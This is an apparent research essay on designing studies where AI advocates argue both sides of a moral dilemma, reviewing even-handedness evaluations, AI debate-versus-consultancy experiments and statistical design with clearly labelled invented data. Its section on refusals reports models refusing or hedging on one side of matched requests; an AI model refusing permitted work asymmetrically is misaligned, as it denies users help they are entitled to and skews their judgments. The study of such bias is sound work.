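Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, are more optimistic about using models as advocates for both sides. They had five models write up to 100 words for each side of questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, or whether doctors should leave one patient paralysed to save four others from paralysis. A second copy of each model acted as a critic, to stop the advocates from conceding. Another copy scored each answer separately, on a scale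 up to 10. The scores for the two sides differed by 1.13 points on average. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that models can generally be steered to either side about equally well.

The average gap of 1.13 points doesn't fully support that conclusion. The judges gave most answers high scores, so 1.13 points may be a good part of the range they used. An average gap also doesn't show how consistently one side scored higher. If the uncle's case scored 8 every time and the case for the sale scored 7, the gap would be only 1 point, but a judge who had to pick the better case would choose the uncle's every time. When Radharapu and colleagues' judges did see both answers together, they took sides much more often than the models had when answering the questions themselves.

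The two studies are compatible. Radharapu and colleagues measured how far apart the scores were, regardless of which side the model favoured, while Carro and colleagues measured which side won and whether the model favoured it. A model that wrote slightly better for its favoured side on every question could produce both results.

Equal scores can also mean that both arguments are weak. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers to 100 everyday conflicts from Reddit, it scored the two sides equally 97 percent of the time, because nearly every answer got a 1. Checking a match therefore has to include how high the scores are as well as how close they are.

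### Refusals, hedging and rejected premises

AI developers test whether their models treat both sides of an issue alike, mostly on political topics. In November 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair were for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. A grader model checked whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether each response included opposing points.

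Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. If a score of 95 percent means that 95 percent of pairs pass, a study with 20 dilemmas would contain one failing pair on average.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. Anthropic checked the grades with GPT-5, which agreed on 92 percent of the pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, some disagreements arose because GPT-5 passed pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was noticeably clearer and more persuasive. A study of paired arguments needs a grader that catches this difference.

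Anthropic now runs the test before each launch. Its *Election safeguards update* reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used the same three measures on models from five developers.

| Model | Volunteered opposing points | Refused | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 3% | 90% |
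| GPT-5.5 | 37% | 1% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 8% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 30% | 10% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27% | 7% | 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse here than in Anthropic's own test, and Grok 4.3 did far worse than Grok 4 had. Differences in set-up may explain part of this, since Anthropic found that a system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) can appreciably change how even-handed the model is. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model's published score will hold for her own prompts.

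For the laptop, the unrequested opposing points matter most. When asked to argue for one side, these models included such points in roughly 30 to 40 percent of responses. An unanswered objection slightly weakens a message on average, so a case for the sale that ends with "though your uncle may be hurt" is at a disadvantage if the uncle's case contains no such line. Training a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily fix this. The method tested in the same work raised one model's even-handedness from 82 to 98 percent and eliminated its refusals, but the model then included unrequested opposing points slightly more often than before.

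Refusals do more damage when they fall on one side. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models matched questions about international conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B had similar overall refusal rates, at 21 and 22 percent of responses. But GPT-OSS-120B refused only one side of a pair in 3.8 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for Qwen3.5-122B. In 22 percent of pairs, Qwen3.5-122B also rejected the premise of one question but not the other. In the laptop dilemma, an advocate might reject the premise by doubting that the $300 offer is genuine, when it should argue about what the seller may do if it is.

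OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) found that refusals were rare in its own models and that lopsided coverage was one of the more common faults. OpenAI counted coverage as lopsided only if the user hadn't asked for a one-sided answer, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model argues a side on request. Bias was greatest when the question used emotionally charged language, which suggests writing the dilemma in neutral language.

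### A procedure for the laptop dilemma

The researcher first settles the exact wording of the question, because it determines what each advocate has to show. If the question is "May the seller take the online offer?", the uncle's advocate has to show that selling online would be wrong, whereas "Should the seller take it?" only requires showing that keeping the promise would be better. The researcher then writes one list of facts for both advocates, because an advocate who can invent facts can win almost any argument. The best argument for the uncle relied on the claim that he had stopped looking for a laptop, which isn't in the original dilemma. Neither advocate may use that claim unless it is added to the list.

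The worst mistake at this stage is to leave out a third option. The seller could phone the uncle, mention the $300 and ask to be released from the promise, or the two of them could settle on $250. Many people would suggest one of these before choosing either verdict. If the study leaves them out, Ruth may endorse the sale after a balanced exchange only because it seems the better of two poor options, while still thinking that the seller should have phoned first.

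To find missing options, the researcher can ask a few dozen people what the seller should do, without giving them a list. Asking models also helps, but their answers depend heavily on which options the prompt lists. In Radharapu and colleagues' work, GPT-4o took a neutral position on 21 percent of the Reddit conflicts when the question was open, and on 73 percent when the prompt listed "debatable" as a possible answer. If people often suggest phoning the uncle, that option can have its own advocate. The researcher could instead state that the uncle is out of reach and the buyer wants an answer within the hour. That takes less work, but the verdict then applies only to sellers who can't reach their uncles.

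Both advocates next get the same brief, with only the verdicts exchanged:

"You are arguing that the seller may take the online offer. Another advocate will argue that the seller may not. Persuade a careful reader in at most 150 words. Use only the listed facts and accept them as true. You may admit a drawback if you answer it, but do not concede the verdict."

Even with identical instructions, one advocate may hedge or refuse while the other complies. A grader can score both cases on the five-point hedging scale in *Jagged Judges* (2026), which runs from 1, a direct argument with no caveats, to 5, an argument whose position is hard to make out. If the case for the sale scores 3 and the uncle's case scores 1, the advocate for the sale should try again. The uncle's advocate should get the same number of attempts, because the best of five drafts will usually be better than a first draft.

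Each advocate writes an opening case without seeing the other's. They then exchange cases and reply at the same time. The advocate for the sale might answer that the seller can make up for the uncle's lost time by helping him find another laptop at $200. The uncle's advocate might answer that a seller who has to compensate him has admitted to owing him something. An advocate might answer a weak version of what the other wrote, so each should quote the sentence it is answering. A rule against new points in the final round stops either side from saving its best argument until the other can no longer reply.

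Defenders of each verdict then read their own side's case. The researcher could recruit 20 people who would sell online and 20 who would keep the promise, and mix the AI text with cases that other defenders have written. If the readers can easily tell that an outsider wrote the AI text, it needs revision. They should also say whether they would put their names to it and what is missing. The last question matters because deleting bad arguments from one model's list can't add those the model left out. Kierans and colleagues, who had one model generate all their reference arguments and whose reviewers mostly removed bad ones, warn of this "monoculture risk".

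This check fails if defenders prefer familiar arguments. They may accept "a promise is a promise" and object to a better argument they haven't heard before. It helps to include a few people who argue professionally, such as philosophers or lawyers, and ask them how strong the argument is while the others judge whether they recognize it. Some verdicts also have no committed defenders. Many people have firm views on abortion, but hardly anyone is committed to defending the right to sell a laptop to the highest bidder.

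If two different models write the cases, they should swap sides and write them again so that any difference in skill cancels out. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80 percent of the time, a gap of 1.39 on the Bradley-Terry scale. That is about seven times the 0.20 that the equivalence test allowed. Swapping can't cancel a leaning that both models share.

To see why, suppose that the two verdicts are equally easy to defend, that model A is more skilled than model B by 0.8, and that arguing against its own leaning costs a model 0.4. (Whether it costs anything is uncertain, given the problems with the evidence.) Both models favour the uncle. The log-odds that the sale wins are then:

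A argues for the sale: 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, or a 60 percent chance

B argues for the sale: −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2, or a 23 percent chance

The average is −0.4, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance. The sale looks weaker only because neither advocate favoured it. If A had favoured the sale and B the uncle, both would have argued for their own view in one round and against it in the other. The effects of arguing against their own views would have cancelled, leaving scores of 0.8 and −0.8, which average zero. So the researcher should ask each model for its own answer before assigning sides, and look for two that disagree. When every available model agrees, reasons from human defenders become more important. Using a single model for both cases removes the skill gap but leaves the 0.4 disadvantage.

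Finally, fresh readers compare the two cases, using the strength measures and the margin that the researcher chose beforehand. If the gap is large, the researcher should look for faults in the advocacy, such as a hedge, an invented fact or the omission of a reason that the defenders wanted. She fixes any faults she finds and tests again. If she finds none, she should accept the gap.

A well-meaning researcher is also most likely to spoil the match during revision, because after each round she knows which side is behind and will find it easier to notice faults in that side's case. Somebody who hasn't seen the results should therefore decide what counts as a fault. If she stops testing as soon as a comparison comes out even, that result may be luck. She should limit the number of rounds in advance, freeze the texts after the last one, and measure the gap once more with readers who have seen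 none of the earlier drafts.

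## Experiments in which people heard AI argue both sides

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have run experiments in which people hear AI argue both sides of a question. They nearly always use questions with a known answer, so that they can check whether two AI advocates bring people closer to the truth than one does. On factual claims, a second advocate does seem to help, mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. There is far less evidence about whether it helps with moral judgments.

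### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

AI developers train their models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. This stops working when the answers draw on much more knowledge than those people have. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate to address this problem. Two equally capable AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right.

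To test whether an opponent helps judges, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI advocate argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. Comparing judges' answers before and after a debate isn't enough, because judges may improve just by learning about the subject, which a single advocate could have taught them. Researchers assign the consultancy advocate the wrong answer about half the time, because if it always argued for the right one, a judge could score perfectly by always agreeing. When Ruth read only the case for the sale, she was in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, except that she couldn't ask questions.

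*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used AI models as judges, also tried tasks in which the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

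When a text is hidden from the judge, the debater with the right answer can quote from it. Ruth has read the same few sentences about the laptop dilemma as the advocates, so they can only point out a consideration she has missed or weighed badly. Her situation is closer to the one in which the early results were mixed.

### COVID-19 claims and opposite prior beliefs

People usually bring opinions to a moral question, but the early debate experiments had not studied how prior beliefs affect judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 candidates and selected 34 who shared the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

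GPT-4o played all the advocates and argued for three rounds, with reference sources to cite. The judge could ask questions during the argument. Each participant judged several claims, which produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
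| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Judges were correct roughly 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy, a statistically significant difference. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the gap for sceptics could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

Accuracy rose by 7 points after debate in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate benefits people with mainstream beliefs most. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, 61 percent of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39 percent of sceptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific authority also trust a fluent adviser who cites papers. The evidence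 for any difference between the groups is weak, though, because a test of whether the effect of prior belief depended on the protocol was not significant (p = 0.13).

Two groups with opposite starting beliefs read the same kind of exchange, and both moved towards the truth by about the same amount. This is encouraging for anyone planning to pair moral arguments.

The consultancies also show that agreement with a single advocate can be some evidence that the advocate is right. Consultants who argued for the right answer persuaded 75 percent of the judges who had disagreed with them, while consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded 51 percent of the judges who had been right. In the bridge experiment, by contrast, readers were about equally likely to agree with ChatGPT whichever side it took. Being right seems to help an advocate when there are sources to cite.

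Debate also gave people a better sense of how much to trust their own answers. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between someone's stated confidence and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one advocate. The consultancy score was worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50 percent".

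### Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5

GPT-4o is an old model, and many people had firm views on COVID-19. In an October 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues used a stronger model on topics that few people know much about. Across five experiments, they analysed the answers of 507 people. They picked ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computing and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair.

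One pair of statements concerned supersonic aircraft. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, writing simultaneously in three turns of up to 100 words each. The copy defending the false statement had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. It wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while its opponent pointed to Concorde.

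Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then either read a debate or took part in a consultancy with the same model, and chose again. Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Accuracy did not change detectably among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment (51.25 percent before and 48.75 percent after).

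Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they did no better than chance at choosing the right answer. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58 to 68.

The debate result of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing, because people who guessed would get 53 or more of 92 answers right about 9 percent of the time. The debate group had also started with unusually low accuracy. Participants who began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a supersonic aircraft, improved from 20 to 44 percent correct. They were still wrong more often than right after reading an advocate who had the facts on its side.

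In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4 percent right, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transferred, since this group was about as accurate as the main debate group. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit may have transferred fully or hardly at all.

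In two further experiments, people discussed the question after reading the debate, either with each other or with two AI models. Discussion among people barely changed accuracy (63.0 percent before and 62.2 after) but raised confidence from 66 to 71. Combining independent answers worked better. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it.

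### Did debate beat consultancy?

Carro and colleagues summarise their main result by saying that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. This summary describes two separate tests, one significant and one not, which don't establish that the protocols differ. If one group had improved by 10 points with p = 0.04 and another by 9 points with p = 0.06, it would be wrong to conclude that only the first treatment works. Establishing a difference requires a test that compares the two changes with each other, and the paper reports no such test for people.

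The published figures allow a rough comparison. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points after debate and fell by 2.5 points after consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 36. On these numbers debate probably did better, but its advantage could be very small or very large.

People in the two discussion experiments also read a debate alone and answered again before any discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, both smaller gains than in the main experiment. With all three experiments combined, the 324 readers gained an average of 10.2 points, reaching 58.6 percent accuracy. That gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, and their final accuracy is clearly above guessing. But the difference from consultancy shrinks to 12.7 points, with an interval from about −3 to 28.

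Consultancy and debate also differed in ways other than the number of advocates. Consultancy judges could question their adviser, whereas debate judges read a finished transcript. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate experiment, and this difference may have affected how carefully people read.

Comparing the two studies makes the case for debate look stronger. The table gives percentages, calculated from the published results, separately for people who were right at first and people who were wrong.

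| Study and protocol | Right at first, then gave up the answer | Wrong at first, then corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (all 324 readers) | 16% | 35% |

In both studies, people who started out wrong corrected themselves no more often after a debate than after a consultancy, but people who started out right gave up their answer less than half as often after a debate. This makes sense because someone who starts out right may meet a consultant who argues unopposed for the wrong answer, while in a debate another advocate defends her answer. Someone who starts out wrong hears the case for the right answer in every debate but in only about half of consultancies, though in a consultancy nobody attacks it.

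Answers that people kept after a debate were also more likely to be right than first answers overall. In the COVID-19 experiment, 73 percent of the kept answers were correct, compared with 63 percent of all first answers. Among the 324 readers of the Claude debates, the figures were 55 and 48 percent. Keeping an answer was therefore some evidence that it was right, though not strong evidence. Participants in both studies gave their first answer before hearing any advocate, whereas Ruth formed her view of the sale while reading one. Neither study shows how well a view formed that way holds up against an opposing argument.

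### AI models as judges

Studies with hundreds of participants are expensive, so researchers would like AI models to do the judging. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of their participants. After debates, these AI judges were right up to 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the human participants. Without personas, GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time. The researchers also used AI judges to test whether the results extended to claims about climate change, which no human participants judged.

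Carro and colleagues found much more mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent after debate, a drop that was not quite significant, and from 84.4 to 76.6 percent after consultancy. For this judge, the researchers compared the two protocols directly and found no difference. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Most of these models could already answer the questions, so they had less room to improve than people did.

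Small models did worst. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. Much of the error came from the order of the arguments. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was right 83 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42 percent when it came second.

Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, to imitate people who start out wrong. Reading a debate reduced these judges' accuracy from 13 to 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17 to 6 percent for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 4 to 20 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with false beliefs had improved far more. The instructions told the models to answer from their assigned belief but to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have confused them. A model playing the part of Ruth therefore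 may not respond to the uncle's case as Ruth would.

### Opposing people's moral judgments

Researchers can count how many people change their minds about a moral dilemma, even though they can't score the answers as right or wrong. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, with 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. The two dilemmas were the bridge case and the switch case, in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley from five people to one.

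Participants rated how appropriate the sacrifice was, from 1 to 6. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing arguments from five perspectives against their view, without appeals to emotion. They read the text aloud and rated the sacrifice again. In the switch case, 32 percent crossed to the other side of the scale, and in the bridge case, 37 percent did.

Older participants reversed their judgment somewhat more often than younger ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The gap was larger in the switch case, where 39 percent of older and 23 percent of younger participants reversed their judgment. In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the bridge case, people with lower scores on an intelligence test were also more likely to do so. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no detectable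 difference. But only 12 percent of the older group had used a language model before, so age and unfamiliarity are hard to separate.

About two thirds of the participants kept their verdict after ChatGPT argued well against it. Their endorsement seems to have survived the challenge, but ChatGPT never argued for the view participants already held. It may have persuaded some of the others only because nobody answered it, as happened when the consultants persuaded people who were right about COVID-19.

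The reversals may also overstate how persuasive the argument was. Everyone received a counterargument, so there was no comparison group to show how many people would have changed their answer if simply asked again. A move from 3 to 4 on the scale counts as a reversal. Because ChatGPT always opposed the first rating, some of the change may be regression to the mean, as in the Hong Kong chatbot study.

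### Arguments for and against an obvious answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a balanced exchange. The researchers took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each question, they chose the correct answer and a wrong one, and had GPT-4o write a short case for and against each answer. People then rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the case for it, the case against it, or both. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings from people who had read no argument.

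One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that people in many households share a bedroom. The table shows how far the average rating moved from the rating without arguments.

| Answers | Case for | Case against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
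| Social situations, wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General knowledge, correct | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| General knowledge, wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Reading both cases changed ratings by roughly the average of their separate effects. For wrong answers, the two effects nearly cancelled, as they had with matched political frames. Even the case in favour lowered ratings of correct answers, so the effects didn't cancel there. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for something obvious as a hint that it isn't obvious.

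As a result, people became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones after reading both sides. On the social questions, the lead of correct answers over wrong ones fell from 1.77 points to 0.97. On the general knowledge questions, it fell from 1.94 to 1.46. By contrast, hearing both sides made people more accurate in the COVID-19 and Claude experiments.

Prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference. Participants in the Claude experiments knew little about exascale computing, so a debate could teach them something. People can work out where to listen to the radio without help, and GPT-4o could only bring up unusual circumstances in which the obvious answer would fail. The two short cases also contained no rebuttals, so participants weren't reminded that most people can shut the bedroom door.

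Some moral verdicts are obvious, such as that a judge should not take a bribe. If people read equally polished arguments for and against a judge taking one, fewer of them might firmly condemn it than if they had read nothing, and the researcher would have damaged a sound judgment by testing it. The danger is smaller in the laptop case, since people disagree about it from the start. But Ruth's belief in keeping promises to family might weaken a little merely because someone defended it.

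### A comparison with deliberative polls

Even without an answer key, researchers can compare AI's influence with that of a process people regard as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls for this comparison. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then give their opinions again. The change in their opinions suggests what the public might think if it had time to consider the issue properly.

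Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

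Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a model. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). There was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

In the deliberative polls, Democrats and Republicans moved 0.31 points closer together on an 11-point scale, but the gap between them hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). This might be because participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to the reasons of people who disagree with them, while a user chatting alone with a model can steer the conversation towards points that suit her. The experiment did not test this explanation.

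This is mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbot conversations. It is weaker evidence about paired arguments, because nobody gave the models opposite sides to defend. Agreement with a deliberative poll also doesn't prove that an opinion is right, since a well-informed group can still be mistaken about what is fair. But the method would suit a study of pairing. If people who heard two matched advocates moved closer to the poll results than people who heard one, and the parties also moved closer together, that would count in favour of pairing without requiring anyone to decide which policy is best.

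### From facts to moral verdicts

None of the studies covered here gave people matched AI arguments for and against a moral verdict and then measured whether they still endorsed it. The bridge and laptop experiments gave each reader advice for only one side. Tamura and colleagues supplied only the opposing case, and Palta and colleagues supplied both cases but asked about common sense.

The gain in accuracy from debate is the result least likely to carry over to moral arguments. The advocate for the true statement about supersonic flight could mention Concorde, and its opponent had to pretend that Concorde didn't work. The two advocates in the laptop case argue from the same facts, which both accept, so neither has to deny anything a reader could look up. If one verdict is better supported, its advocate has to establish this by reasoning alone, and these experiments don't show how well people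 follow such reasoning.

The effects on how people change their minds are more likely to carry over to moral questions. An unopposed advocate made people more confident without making them more accurate, and adding an opponent made them less likely to abandon a first answer that was right. A researcher could look for both patterns in the laptop case. She might find that 40 percent of people give up their first verdict after hearing one opposing case, but only 20 percent do so when another advocate defends it. She could not tell whether the second advocate had helped people keep a good judgment or a prejudice, whereas with COVID-19 claims she could check whether the people who held firm were right.

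Carro and colleagues say they avoided subjective questions for this reason. They note that a debate might well shift people's views on such questions, but that this would not show people's judgment had improved. They plan to study subjective questions separately, with different measures, such as bias and fairness.

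## Designing and analysing a study with paired arguments

Once both cases are written, the researcher has to decide who reads which. Giving both to Ruth and asking for her verdict wouldn't reveal much, because nobody can know what she would have said after reading only one case, or neither. The researcher needs other people for that comparison, and has to randomly assign what each of them reads.

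### Four groups

In the simplest useful design, everyone reads the laptop dilemma, and a computer then randomly assigns each person to one of four groups. One group reads no argument, one reads the case for the sale, one reads the case for the uncle, and one reads both cases in random order, since order can affect opinions. Everyone then answers the same question: may the seller take the online offer?

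| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Sale case and no argument | The persuasive effect of the case for the sale |
| Uncle's case and no argument | The persuasive effect of the case for the uncle |
| Both cases and no argument | The net effect of the exchange |
| Both cases and sale case | How far the uncle's case moves people who also read the case for the sale |
| Both cases and uncle's case | How far the sale case moves people who also read the case for the uncle |

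These differences have that meaning only if the groups differ in nothing but the arguments they read. Someone who reads two cases spends longer on the dilemma than someone who reads none, so the researcher should make up the difference in reading time with a neutral retelling, as Landes and colleagues did. All four groups should also get the same notice that some participants will read persuasive text by an AI, because such a warning can halve an argument's effect. Replies are best left for a fifth group, since an advocate's reply makes no sense to people who have read only one side.

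A result could also depend on one unusually persuasive phrase. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2022) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using 336 arguments, 14 for each side of 12 British policy issues, each built on a different rhetorical element. A researcher running a study on a laptop could use far fewer, perhaps five texts per side, and randomly choose which one each person reads. If the result disappears when the researcher leaves out one text, the finding applies only to that text.

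### An example with 400 people in each group

The data in this table are invented.

| Group | Endorse the sale | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 160 of 400 | 40% |
| Case for the sale | 232 of 400 | 58% |
| Case for the uncle | 108 of 400 | 27% |
| Both cases | 188 of 400 | 47% |

Alone, the case for the sale raises endorsement by 18 points, and the case for the uncle lowers it by 13. People who read both endorse the sale 7 points more often than people who read nothing. The standard error of that gain is

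√(0.40 × 0.60/400 + 0.47 × 0.53/400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.1 to 13.9 points. The gain is statistically significant, but only just, and the true figure could be almost nothing or twice as large as it looks.

If the true gain is 7 points, another study of the same size would have only about a 52 percent chance of finding it significant. For an 80 percent chance, each group needs

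n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 0.07² ≈ 780

people, or more than 3,000 in all. Small studies also exaggerate. With 400 people a group, a gain has to reach nearly 7 points to count as significant, so if the true gain were 4 points, every significant result in the expected direction would overstate it.

### Why a gain of 7 points is not a measure of merit

Most of the sale's 7-point gain in the exchange could be expected from how people responded to each text alone. Adding the two separate shifts to the starting figure gives 40 + 18 − 13 = 45 percent, a gain of 5 points. Those 5 points reflect how much more persuasive the text for the sale was, and a text can be more persuasive without having the better reasons. The result is therefore weak evidence that the better reasons favour the sale.

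The remaining 2 points are the estimated effect of people being able to compare the cases. The confidence interval is wide, from about −7 to 11, because it combines the sampling error of all four groups. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would take roughly 18,000 people in each group.

The remainder also depends on what "adding" means. If the researcher adds the shifts in log-odds, the scale used for comparing arguments, the prediction is 43 percent instead of 45. In Palta and colleagues' experiment on common sense, people who read both cases moved by about the average of the separate effects, which here would give 42.5 percent. The invented data are compatible with all three predictions. A researcher who wants to claim that a balanced exchange did more than combine the two arguments' separate effects should therefore name the rule she expects before collecting data, and needs a much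 larger study.

The data also do not establish that the case for the sale was more persuasive. The 18-point rise exceeds the 13-point fall by 5 points, with an interval from about −7 to 17. Both shifts are measured from the no-argument group, so an unusually low figure in that group would exaggerate the rise and shrink the fall. Putting extra people in that group reduces this risk.

### Adding deliberately unequal cases

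Suppose instead that 40 percent had endorsed the sale after reading both cases, the same share as after reading nothing. The two cases might have been equally strong, or the participants might have skimmed them and noticed only that there was something to say on each side. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher can add groups that read pairs of cases with clearly unequal strength.

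One extra group reads the strong case for the sale with the weak objection about warm feelings. Another reads the strong case for the uncle with a weak case for the sale, such as that an extra $100 is always nice. If the study can detect a mismatch, endorsement of the sale should be higher in the first group than in the matched group, and lower in the second. Suppose it is 56 percent in the first group, 33 percent in the second and 47 percent in the matched group. With 400 people in each group, the 9-point difference has a confidence interval from about 2 to 16 points, and the 14-point difference is even clearer.

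If all three figures came out near 47, the matched pair's result would not be evidence of a match, because a badly mismatched pair had produced the same result. But passing this test with a very weak argument shows only that the study can detect a large difference. A harder check would use a text that readers preferred 40 percent of the time in earlier comparisons, since that difference is closer in size to those an equivalence test is meant to rule out.

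### Who the survivors are

In the invented data, 58 of every hundred people endorse the sale after reading the case for it. If the case dissuades no one who would otherwise have endorsed the sale, 40 of those 58 would have endorsed it anyway and only 18 were persuaded by the argument. Ruth, who began on the uncle's side, is one of the 18.

The assumption can fail, since Palta and colleagues found that arguing for an obvious answer made people doubt it. A greedy-sounding argument for the sale might also put people off. If it put off 5 of the 40 people who would have endorsed the sale without it, it must have won over 23 others for the total to reach 58. Only 35 of those 58 would then have endorsed the sale without the argument.

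After both cases, 47 in every hundred people endorse the sale, which looks as if 47 of the 58 endorsements, or 81 percent, survived. That reading also assumes that the uncle's case moves nobody towards the sale. Even if both assumptions hold, those who still endorse the sale could be quite different people.

| Endorsers per hundred readers | Would endorse anyway | Persuaded by the sale case | Total |
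|---|---|---|---|
| After the case for the sale | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| After both, if everyone who would endorse anyway holds firm | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| After both, if everyone persuaded holds firm | 29 | 18 | 47 |

If the people who would have endorsed anyway all hold firm, 11 of the 18 people like Ruth give up the verdict when they read the uncle's case. If the 18 persuaded people all hold firm, only people who favoured the sale from the start change their minds. The group percentages are the same in both situations and in any mix of the two, so we can't use them to tell which occurred. An 81 percent survival rate is therefore a poor guide to how well endorsements produced by an argument hold up.

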